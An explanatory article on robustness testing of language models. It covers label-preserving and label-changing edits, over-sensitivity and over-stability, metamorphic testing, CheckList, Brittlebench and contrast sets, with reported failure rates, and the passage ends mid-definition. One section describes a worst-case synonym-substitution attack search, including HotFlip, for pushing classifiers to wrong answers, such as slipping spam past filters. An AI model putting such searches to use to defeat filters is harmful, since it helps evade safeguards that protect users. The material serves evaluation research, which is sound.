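# Two kinds of robustness test for language models: changes that should leave the answer alone and changes that should alter it

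## What the two kinds of test measure

A robustness test for a language model edits an input and checks whether the model's answer depends on the parts of the input that should decide it. Researchers usually grade models by accuracy, the share of test items answered correctly, which is a broader measure. A good model keeps its answer when an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and changes its answer to match when an edit alters the correct one.

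Suppose the task is to decide whether a reviewer liked a film, and the input is this:

> The film runs for two hours and I enjoyed every minute.

A tester can rewrite the review from top to bottom and keep the opinion:

> I never once looked at my watch. When the credits came up I was sorry to leave.

Or she can change one word and reverse it:

> The film runs for two hours and I regretted every minute.

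The rewrite shares only the words "I" and "the" with the original, but any reader would still call it favourable. The one-word edit keeps ten of the original's eleven words but is unfavourable. Suppose a model has learned only to answer "favourable" when a review contains the phrase "every minute" and "unfavourable" when it doesn't. It would label the original correctly, but it would wrongly switch to "unfavourable" on the rewrite, which lacks the phrase, and wrongly stay with "favourable" on the one-word edit, which still contains it.

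### The two requirements

Let x be the source item (the unedited input) and x′ an edited version of it. Write f(x) for the model's answer to x, and O(x) for the correct label of x, that is, the answer competent human judges would give whatever the model says. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use nearly the same symbols, with O standing for "oracle". An edit is label-preserving if O(x′) = O(x) and label-changing if O(x′) ≠ O(x). A robust model then has to meet two requirements:

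- Invariance: if O(x′) = O(x), then f(x′) = f(x).
- Change: if O(x′) ≠ O(x), then f(x′) = O(x′).

An invariance test compares the model's answers before and after an edit that should leave the answer alone. A model can pass while being wrong both times, and a tester can run the test without knowing the correct label, as long as she knows that the edit didn't change it. When the edit should change the answer, the test compares the model's answer with the correct label for the edited input, so somebody has to supply that label.

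A test whose changes should alter the answer could require only that the model's new answer differ from its old one, f(x′) ≠ f(x), rather than that the new answer be correct. The two requirements are equivalent when there are only two labels and the model answers the original item correctly. With three labels, a model can meet the weaker requirement and still be wrong. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a model can switch from "follows" to "neither" when the correct label has become "contradicts". The weaker requirement is useful where no single answer is correct, and *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) uses it for conversation. If "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", many replies are acceptable, but a promise to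 bring the coffee is not.

If the model answered the source item correctly, both requirements reduce to f(x′) = O(x′), which is accuracy on edited items. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) write both requirements in this form in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of work on natural language processing, and call the two lines of research complementary. It would still be a mistake to pool the scores, because a pooled score can hide opposite failures. A model that gives the same answer to everything meets the invariance requirement perfectly. With two labels, a model that changes its answer after any edit meets the change requirement on every source item it got right. If both models start from correct answers and face an even mix of the two kinds of edit, each scores 50%, although they fail on opposite halves of the test.

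### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A model is over-sensitive when it changes its answer although the correct label has not changed (O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x)). It is over-stable when it keeps its answer although the correct label has changed (O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x)). Niu and Bansal tested dialogue models for both, with edits they called Should-Not-Change and Should-Change. Chen and colleagues call inputs built to cause these failures fickle and obstinate adversarial examples, respectively. Other researchers call over-stability "undersensitivity" or "excessive invariance".

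That last name comes from work on images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made pictures with quite different contents to which a classifier gave exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 of its categories. Earlier research had mostly studied the opposite fault, in which a change too faint for a person to see makes the classifier switch category.

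A model can have both faults on a single item. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to say whether two questions ask the same thing. It correctly judged "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" a duplicate of another question about the main difference between the two, with 92.2% confidence. It switched to "non-duplicate", with 92.3% confidence, when "digital" was changed to "digitized". When "difference" was changed to "sameness" instead, it still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

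Jacobsen and colleagues show that over-sensitivity and over-stability describe pairs of inputs, so the same mistake can count as either. Suppose a model calls "I regretted every minute" favourable. Compared with "I enjoyed every minute", which the model also calls favourable, the mistake is over-stability, because the correct label changed and the model's answer did not. It is over-sensitivity when compared with another unfavourable review that the model judges correctly, because the two reviews have the same correct label but get different answers. The errors a test can find therefore depend on which pairs the tester builds.

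### Size of the edit and effect on the label

Edits differ in size as well as in effect, which gives four combinations. "Size" here means how much of the surface text is different.

| | Correct label kept | Correct label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | "The film runs for two hours and I enjoyed evrey minute." | "The film runs for two hours and I regretted every minute." |
| Large edit | "I never once looked at my watch. When the credits came up I was sorry to leave." | "Ninety minutes of shouting. I want my money back." |

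Passing is stronger evidence of robustness in some cells than in others. A crude rule could repeat the old answer when the new text looks much like the old one and give the other answer when it looks very different. This rule uses no information about films or opinions, yet it handles the typo and the demand for a refund correctly, because the similar text keeps its label and the dissimilar one changes it. It fails on the full rewrite and the one-word reversal, where similarity suggests the wrong label, so those two are the sharpest tests. Chen and colleagues state this condition formally: the label-preserving version lies further from x than the label-changing version does. Researchers studying image classifiers first worked out how this mismatch affects training. Niu and Bansal's dialogue edits include natural examples. "How old are you" and "What's your age" share no words but ask the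 same thing, while "install Ubuntu" and "uninstall Ubuntu" differ by two letters and ask for opposite things.

Tests that apply a label-preserving edit are usually called invariance tests, a name familiar from the 2020 testing method CheckList. Many of them make only small edits, such as introducing typos, swapping neighbouring words or substituting synonyms. Wang and colleagues point out that most work on images assumes that a small enough change cannot alter the correct label, and that much of the work on text adopted this assumption. It is reasonable for pixels but shaky for text, because changing one word can reverse the correct label. It also steers testers away from heavy rewrites, which would be a harder test of invariance.

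The easy cells are still useful because a failure there is strong evidence of a serious flaw. Niu and Bansal studied DynoNet, a model for a game in which two bots chat to find the one entry that appears in both of their private databases. They replaced the words in the bots' messages with random ones, but in one version they kept the names of database entries. These edits had little or no effect on the model, so they concluded that it ignored everything in the messages except those names.

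### Where the idea comes from

Software testers were checking programs by comparing two of their outputs before language models existed. Testers usually compare an output with the correct one, but sometimes nobody knows the correct output. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces a solution with the example of a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12). For every x, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ, she knows the program has a fault, even if she doesn't know the correct value. The program may still be wrong if the results agree, since one that returned zero for every input would pass, just as a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test.

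The method is called metamorphic testing, and it has covered both kinds of edit since it was introduced in a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. The report proposed deriving new tests from a test that a program has already passed. In some derived tests, the output should stay the same. For example, the shortest route from a to b through an undirected network must be as long as the shortest route from b to a. In others, the output should change in a way the tester can work out in advance. If a program finds the number 25 at position 6 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, then a search for 18 should return 5 and a search for 40 should return 7. The buggy program in the report's example finds 25 correctly but misses both 18 and 40.

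A test can also check the direction of a change in output instead of requiring the outputs to be equal. Segura and colleagues describe a search engine test in which adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. The engine passed, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". A directional expectation test for a language model likewise specifies which way the output may or must move. For example, adding "I want my money back" to a review should not make the model rate it more favourably.

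Metamorphic testing suits language models because many of their tasks have no single correct output to compare with. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. Its introductory example is an invariance test. A sentiment classifier should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label, and a tester can check this without deciding which label is correct.

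Label-changing tests also have a predecessor in linguistics, the minimal pair: two words that differ in one sound and mean different things, such as "pat" and "bat". Linguists use such pairs to show that a language treats the two sounds as distinct. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a test of machine intelligence with a similar design. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, where the change reverses what an ambiguous expression refers to. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reproduce Terry Winograd's original example on their page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. A rule based only on the words the two sentences share gives the same answer for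 both, so it gets at least one wrong.

Minimal pairs have since become a standard way to test what language models have learned about grammar. *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark for English, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, which differ as "that chair" and "those chair" do. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), the method has spread to more than a hundred languages. Contrast sets apply the same idea to tasks such as reading comprehension. They group a source item with close variants, most of which have a different correct label.

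### Why held-out accuracy misses both failures

Held-out accuracy is a model's score on test items it has not seen but that come from the same collection as its training data, usually by a random split. It can reveal that a model has only memorised its training items, but not that it relies on a shortcut, which is a surface cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being what the task is about. A random split puts the cue in both the training and test data.

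Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding more pictures of the same kind, however many, could not distinguish between these rules.

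Suppose the "every minute" model is tested on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable held-out reviews, and that the phrase occurs, improbably, in 450 of the favourable reviews and 50 of the unfavourable ones. The model scores 90%, and it gets 450 of the favourable reviews right because they contain the phrase. If those 450 are rewritten to remove the phrase but keep the opinion, the model gets them all wrong. If they are instead rewritten to reverse the opinion but keep the phrase, it also gets them all wrong. On these reviews, the same shortcut makes the model completely over-sensitive to the first change and completely over-stable under the second, despite its 90% score.

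Real datasets have cues of this kind. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In both the training and test portions, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" are common in contradictions but almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model that takes "cat" as a sign of contradiction therefore scores better on both portions. Gardner and colleagues recommend small label-changing edits because they change the correct label while leaving such cues in place. When an edit is meant to preserve the label, a larger rewrite is a better test of whether a model depends on these cues, because it removes more of them along with the original wording.

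In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) showed how far held-out scores can overstate a model's reading comprehension. They added one distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the correct answer to the question. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but switched to Jeff Dean when the added sentence gave Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores on the same questions fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from ordinary mistakes, because the scoring used the worst result from up to five versions of each item.

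Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability because the system treats the sentence that answers the question and the sentence that only resembles it as the same. If we instead compare the original paragraph with the longer one, the system is over-sensitive, because it changes its answer when it should not.

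## Building tests in which the answer should stay the same

A tester builds an invariance test in four steps:

1. Name a property that should not matter. If the task is to decide whether a message to an airline is a complaint, the city that the passenger mentions should not matter.
2. Choose an edit that varies this property and nothing else, such as replacing one city with another.
3. Apply the edit to many source items.
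4. Run the model on each source item and on its edited version, and compare the two answers.

The second step needs the most care, because an edit that affects too many parts of the prompt tests several things at once. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds typos only to the wording of each problem and leaves the system instructions and answer-format markers unchanged. In programming tasks, it adds typos only to the docstring, the plain-language description of what the code should do. A typo in the code itself could stop the program from running, and then nobody could tell whether the model had misread the task.

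The fourth step needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. Exact match works for fixed labels, but two free-text answers can differ in wording and agree in content. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and used a similarity score to compare free-text answers. In a control that left the input unchanged, 10% of pairs still counted as failures, presumably because a model can answer the same input differently on two runs and because the similarity score sometimes misjudges a pair. Paraphrases failed 17% of the time and keyboard typos 21%. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks differed between edits, but it suggests that a good part of a raw failure rate can arise without any edit.

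### Why these tests need no labelled data

A tester who knows that an edit preserves the label can detect an error whenever the model's answer changes, without knowing which answer is correct. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, and it answered "neutral". When they paraphrased the input, it answered "entailment". The paraphrase preserved the label, so at least one answer had to be wrong. The first answer was correct, because the second sentence described a man performing, and he might only have been playing at home.

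These tests take little work to build. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that people have to label each new test item separately, whereas a tester can define a rule such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer" once and apply it to millions of inputs. Any text of the right kind can serve as a source item, including text that nobody has labelled.

The price is that consistent mistakes go unnoticed. Cho and colleagues used datasets that did have labels, so they could check. In about 27% of their tests, the model's answer to the source item was wrong and the model passed anyway. In another 11%, the source answer was right and the model failed, which usually points to a mistake on the edited version that a labelled test of the source items alone would have missed. (Some of these tests expected the answer to change, but most expected it to stay the same.)

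### Edits from small to large

A tester can apply the whole range of edits to the same film review, which originally reads "I saw this film in Boston last week and enjoyed every minute."

| Edit | Edited version |
|---|---|
| Typo | "I saw this flim in Boston last week and enjoyed every minute." |
| Synonym | "I saw this movie in Boston last week and enjoyed every minute." |
| Swapped place | "I saw this film in Denver last week and enjoyed every minute." |
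| Irrelevant text | "I saw this film in Boston last week and enjoyed every minute. The cinema is on the third floor." |
| Sentence structure | "Last week, in Boston, I saw this film and enjoyed every minute." |
| Full paraphrase | "I was in Boston last week and went to see this. When the credits came up I was sorry to leave." |
| Dialect | "Saw this film in Boston last week. Pure dead brilliant, so it wis, fae start tae finish." |

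The model that labels as favourable only reviews that contain "every minute" passes the first five tests and fails the last two, because only those larger edits remove that phrase.

A larger edit makes it less certain that the original label still applies. The misspelling "flim" clearly leaves the opinion unchanged. The paraphrase is still favourable, but if the task were to predict a rating out of five stars, "sorry to leave" might get four where "enjoyed every minute" got five. Even a synonym can change the right answer in some tasks. Cho and colleagues note that "tallest building" and "highest building" call for the same answer to a factual question, while a change from "great" to "superb" may legitimately raise a sentiment score. When they checked a sample of reported failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults, and unsuitable edits were the most common cause of false alarms.

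Typos can damage a label too, although they look like the safest edit in the table. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words of a prompt, either with a keyboard slip ("expkains") or by swapping two neighbouring letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um". Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard slips and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but was 84.0% with fillers. They attribute the difference to typos breaking familiar words into rare fragments, whereas fillers leave the original words intact.

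However, part of that fall came from swaps that changed the problem, rather than from over-sensitivity. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, which changes the correct answer. When the swap hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it did not. The 33% is better evidence of a real weakness, and newer models share it to some degree. Averaged over four benchmarks, keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

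Irrelevant text can be harmless or very harmful, depending on how much it resembles an answer. Jia and Liang designed their added sentence about Jeff Dean to look like an answer, whereas an "um" cannot be mistaken for one. A test of whether a model can ignore irrelevant text therefore has to include text that looks like an answer as well as simple filler.

Larger edits also make it harder to identify what caused a failure. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses typos, synonyms and machine paraphrases, and describes paraphrase as the more challenging edit because it can change both syntax and word choice. If both change and the model's answer does too, the tester cannot tell which was responsible. Dialect edits are also hard to check, because only people who know the dialect can confirm that the meaning stayed the same. Few test suites include dialect edits, though the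 FLUKE framework has edits ranging from spelling to dialect and style.

### Random edits and searches for the worst edit

A tester can also use the model's responses, which the methods described so far don't use, to search for the edit that does the most damage. In a synonym-substitution attack, the attacker typically starts by listing acceptable substitutes for each word in the input. She then removes the words one at a time to find which most affect the model's confidence in its answer. Starting with the most influential word, she tries each substitute and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, then moves on to the next word. She stops when the answer changes or she runs out of words.

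Let f(x) be the model's answer to item x, and let S(x) be the set of allowed edits of x. A random test draws one x′ from S(x) and checks whether f(x′) = f(x). A worst-case test requires f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and a search is a practical way to look for a counterexample. The two tests can give very different failure rates for the same model. Suppose each item has twenty allowed edits, each with an independent 5% chance of changing the answer. On average, a random test then finds a failure on 5% of items, while a search through all twenty edits finds at least one failure on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of items.

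Which figure matters depends on who writes the inputs. Ordinary users make mistakes without regard to the model, so the 5% figure applies to them. Someone trying to get spam past a filter can test many wordings and send the one that works, so the 64% figure is more accurate for her. But because the search selects substitutes for their effect on the answer, it tends to pick the bad synonyms on the list, the ones that changed the meaning. A worst-case test therefore needs a stricter check of its edits than a random one.

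Some searches use the model's internals to choose substitutes. HotFlip, for instance, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would increase the model's error. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip with random replacement at the same positions, which separates the effect of choosing a damaging word from the effect of choosing a sensitive position.

### CheckList

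Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned these ideas into a general method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, robustness to typos, the handling of names and places, negation, and the order of events. The columns are three types of test: simple examples with known labels, invariance tests, and directional expectation tests. The tester considers how each type of test might probe each capability, although some cells stay empty.

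CheckList helps testers produce many cases from templates, which are sentences with slots, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester lists words for each slot, and the software generates every combination, including "I didn't love the food." A language model can suggest more words, which the tester then filters. Templates suit invariance tests because the tester can vary one slot and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. With the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}", Ribeiro and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier built on BERT always answered "negative" when the first slot held "black" or "gay", and "positive" when it held "Asian" or "straight". They knew that the correct label was neutral, but the difference between the answers would have revealed the fault even if they hadn't.

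The other way is a perturbation function, a small program that edits existing text. CheckList includes functions that swap neighbouring characters, change contractions, and replace the names of people and places. Ribeiro and colleagues ran several of them on unlabelled tweets to airlines and sent the results to three commercial sentiment systems. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models that they had trained on film reviews. A model failed an item only if its answer changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so small wobbles near the border between two labels did not count. The failure rates, in per cent, were:

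| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Exchange one neutral word for another | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add random web addresses or user names | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

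Ribeiro and colleagues queried the commercial systems in November 2019, so these figures are out of date, but they still show why a test needs more than one kind of edit. Google's system was twice as sensitive to a change of location as to a typo, while Amazon's failed most often on random web addresses and user names. BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary test data, and no one could have told from those scores that changing "Cuba" to "Canada" would sometimes alter their answers.

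The same edit can serve either kind of test, depending on where it is made. In a task that asks whether two questions are duplicates, replacing a name in both questions should not change the answer. BERT failed this test 11.8% of the time. If the name changes in only one question, the two are no longer duplicates.

Some evidence suggests that the grid helps people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model. Those who worked unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they thought worth investigating, while those who had the list of capabilities and the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. The participants wrote only tests with known labels, so the study supports the grid and the templates more than it supports invariance tests.

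### Brittlebench: many edits on standard benchmarks

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied label-preserving edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks, among them MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
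- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrase rewords the question, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

They count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains what a reader needs to find it. To check the four riskiest word-level edits, they had GPT-5 compare 2,400 edited questions with the originals. It found five in which the edit had damaged something crucial, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. This check is more thorough than most studies make, but it slightly underestimates the damage because the judges saw the original beside the edited version, which makes garbled words easier to read.

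The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the six benchmarks, in percentage points, under the most damaging edit in each group. The models were given no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
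| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise hurt every model by a similar amount, including the two commercial ones, which date from 2025. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may understate what it can do. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Putting quotation marks around the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy but barely affected GPT-5's.

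Paraphrase, the largest edit, hurt performance least for every model except GPT-5, which seems to contradict the idea that larger edits make harder tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be more robust to free rewording, or that a paraphrase written by a language model makes a question easier by putting it into more standard language. If the second explanation is right, the paraphrases replaced the original wording with wording that suits the models even better. A human rewrite in an unusual style would be a harder test.

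Romanou and colleagues also tested two tasks in which the model writes out its answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, mostly because the model imitated the split words in the prompt. It wrote "i nt" for "int" in its own code, and the programs would not run. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the problem.

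Their brittleness score measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The total variance of its right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

- V_item, the variance of pᵢ across questions, which reflects some questions being harder than others.
- V_prompt, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which reflects the same question going right in one version and wrong in another.

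Brittleness is V_prompt divided by the sum of V_item and V_prompt. If a model answers one question correctly in every version and a second question correctly in half of them, V_item is 0.0625 and V_prompt is 0.125, so its brittleness is two thirds. Romanou and colleagues found a brittleness of roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so any random variation between runs counts as brittleness. A harsher set of edits would also raise the score, so it can be used to compare models on the same edits but is not a fixed property of a model.

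A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two closely ranked models counted as a change. For most edits, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.8 or higher. The exceptions were quotation marks, at 0.67, and line breaks, at 0.63.

Differences in settings make it hard to compare such figures across studies. Brittlebench's typo function alters each word with a probability of one half, while Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten. Yet the heavier typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 4.3 points, while the lighter ones lowered GPT-5.4's by 9.3. The models, benchmarks and typo programs all differ, so it is unclear which of them explains the gap. *perturber* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a shared catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, each with one fixed definition, so that "typos" can mean the same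 thing in different studies.

### Synonyms against sentence structure

Paraphrase changes words and syntax together. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed them separately and tested 23 models. To change the words, they told a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to substitute synonyms but keep technical terms. To change the syntax, they used a parser to identify the grammatical parts of each sentence and a set of rules to determine which transformations were possible. Turning an active sentence into a passive one, for example, requires a subject and a direct object. Llama then carried out the transformation while keeping the words.

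They used three benchmarks: MMLU, the reading comprehension test SQuAD, and AMEGA, in which models answer open questions about clinical cases and receive up to 50 points per case. The average losses were:

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, percentage points) | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD (F1, percentage points) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 |

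Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. The direction is the same on all three benchmarks, but the large gap on MMLU may have another cause. One of their examples asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym edit changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", so even a student who knew the theory well might hesitate. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the edited items, so the share of questions damaged in this way is unknown.

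Two other results fit the suspicion that the edits damaged some MMLU questions. Synonym edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 9.3 points here, but the word-changing paraphrases in Brittlebench, which GPT-4o wrote, lowered it by only 0.8. Larger models also lost more on MMLU than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Damaged questions would produce this pattern. If an edit made 10% of four-option questions unanswerable, a model that scored 85% would drop by about 6 points, while a model that was already guessing would lose nothing. On SQuAD, where the edit had to leave the answer string unchanged, larger models tended to lose less.

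The models' rankings hardly changed on MMLU, even though the losses were largest there, because most of the stronger models lost similar amounts. The least stable results had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.87. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed order. These changes matter much more to somebody choosing between two close competitors than to somebody choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

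### Names and number formats in mathematics problems

In mathematics problems, the edits can be smaller and the label more secure. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs from GSM8K. In 341 of them they replaced the characters' names, and in the other 336 they rewrote numbers in an equivalent form, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Neither edit affects the arithmetic. They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem and got the edited version wrong:

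| Model | Names | Number formats | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are very high for such mild edits, and at least one is hard to accept. A model can flip only on problems it first solved, and the percentages are shares of all pairs, so Mistral 7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format group. Zhu and colleagues found that a later version of the model solved 39.7% of unedited GSM8K problems. Differences in prompts and samples might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

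A scoring fault could also inflate the number-format column. The models had to write their final answer after a marker, and a program compared it with the correct number. If a model had just read "5 dollars" and included the word "dollars" in its own answer, a strict program might mark a correct answer wrong. The name swaps do not carry this risk, so their rates of 18% to 27% are safer evidence of over-sensitivity. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

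## Building tests in which the answer should change

When an edit should change the answer, the tester has to specify what the model should do. She can specify the direction in which the output may move, which takes little work but misses many faults. Or she can specify the new correct label, which usually requires someone to edit and label the items by hand.

### Directional expectation tests

Suppose a tester adds the sentence "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline. Let s(x) be the model's score for how positive the tweet is, from 0 to 1, and let x′ be the tweet with the insult. A directional expectation test can set one of three requirements:

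| Requirement | Rule for passing | A model that ignores the insult |
|---|---|---|
| The score must not move the wrong way | s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1 | Passes |
| The score must move the right way | s(x′) < s(x) | Fails |
| The answer must become a stated label | f(x′) = "negative" | Fails, unless it already called the tweet negative |

In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues used the most lenient rule for adding an insult to a tweet. A model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. The rule works on unlabelled tweets, and it doesn't penalize a model for failing to lower the score of a tweet that is already very negative. "Your service sucks" might score 0.02 before the insult is added, so even a perfect model could barely lower it.

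The catalogue of 191 test rules that Cho and colleagues compiled includes the stricter rule that the score must move in the right direction. For example, adding negative text should make the result more negative, and changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger. A tester who uses such rules has to leave out items whose scores can't move any further in that direction.

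The lenient rule cannot detect over-stability. If a model ignores the added sentence, then s(x′) = s(x), the score has risen by zero, and the model passes. CheckList's failure rates for added phrases, in per cent, therefore count only movements in the wrong direction:

| Added phrase | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as "You are extraordinary." | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
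| Negative, such as "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

For about a third of the tweets, adding an insult made Google's system rate the tweet as clearly more positive. A system that averaged the sentiment of separate sentences could behave this way, because a mild insult would raise the average for a furious complaint. This would still be a fault, since no reader would think the insult had made the tweet kinder.

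BERT's 0.0% failure rate could mean that it treated every insult as negative or that the insults had no effect on its score. Another CheckList test suggests the first explanation, because BERT also made no mistakes on short labelled sentences such as "I despised that aircraft." RoBERTa got only 0.2% of those sentences wrong, yet the insults moved its score the wrong way in 13.2% of tweets. A model can evidently handle a word correctly in a simple sentence and still respond wrongly when the word follows other text.

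A test that specifies the correct label can catch over-stability. Ribeiro and colleagues took pairs of duplicate questions and changed a name in only one question of each pair, for example from "Donald Trump" to "John Green". This changed the correct label to "not duplicates", but BERT failed on 35.1% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 30.1%. BERT failed about three times as often as it did when the name changed in both questions.

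Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a much larger edit, keeping only a question's first word and its names and letting a language model fill in the rest. A question about getting a US visa if Donald Trump was elected became "Will the US accept Donald Trump?" BERT and RoBERTa failed on 30.0% and 32.8% of these pairs. The shared names seem to have been enough to make many of the pairs look like duplicates.

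Sometimes a rule can supply the new label without anybody reading the item. Terragni's example is swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation. If a model reads "Anna taught Ben" and answers that Anna is Ben's teacher, it should answer that Ben is Anna's teacher when the names are swapped. Such rules are uncommon, and most of the rules in Cho and colleagues' catalogue require an equivalent output.

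### Contrast sets

In a contrast set, every edited item has its own correct label. Gardner and colleagues start from the idea of a decision boundary, by which they mean the division of all possible inputs into regions with different correct labels. Nobody can test the whole boundary, so they test it near selected source items. The local decision boundary around a source item x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

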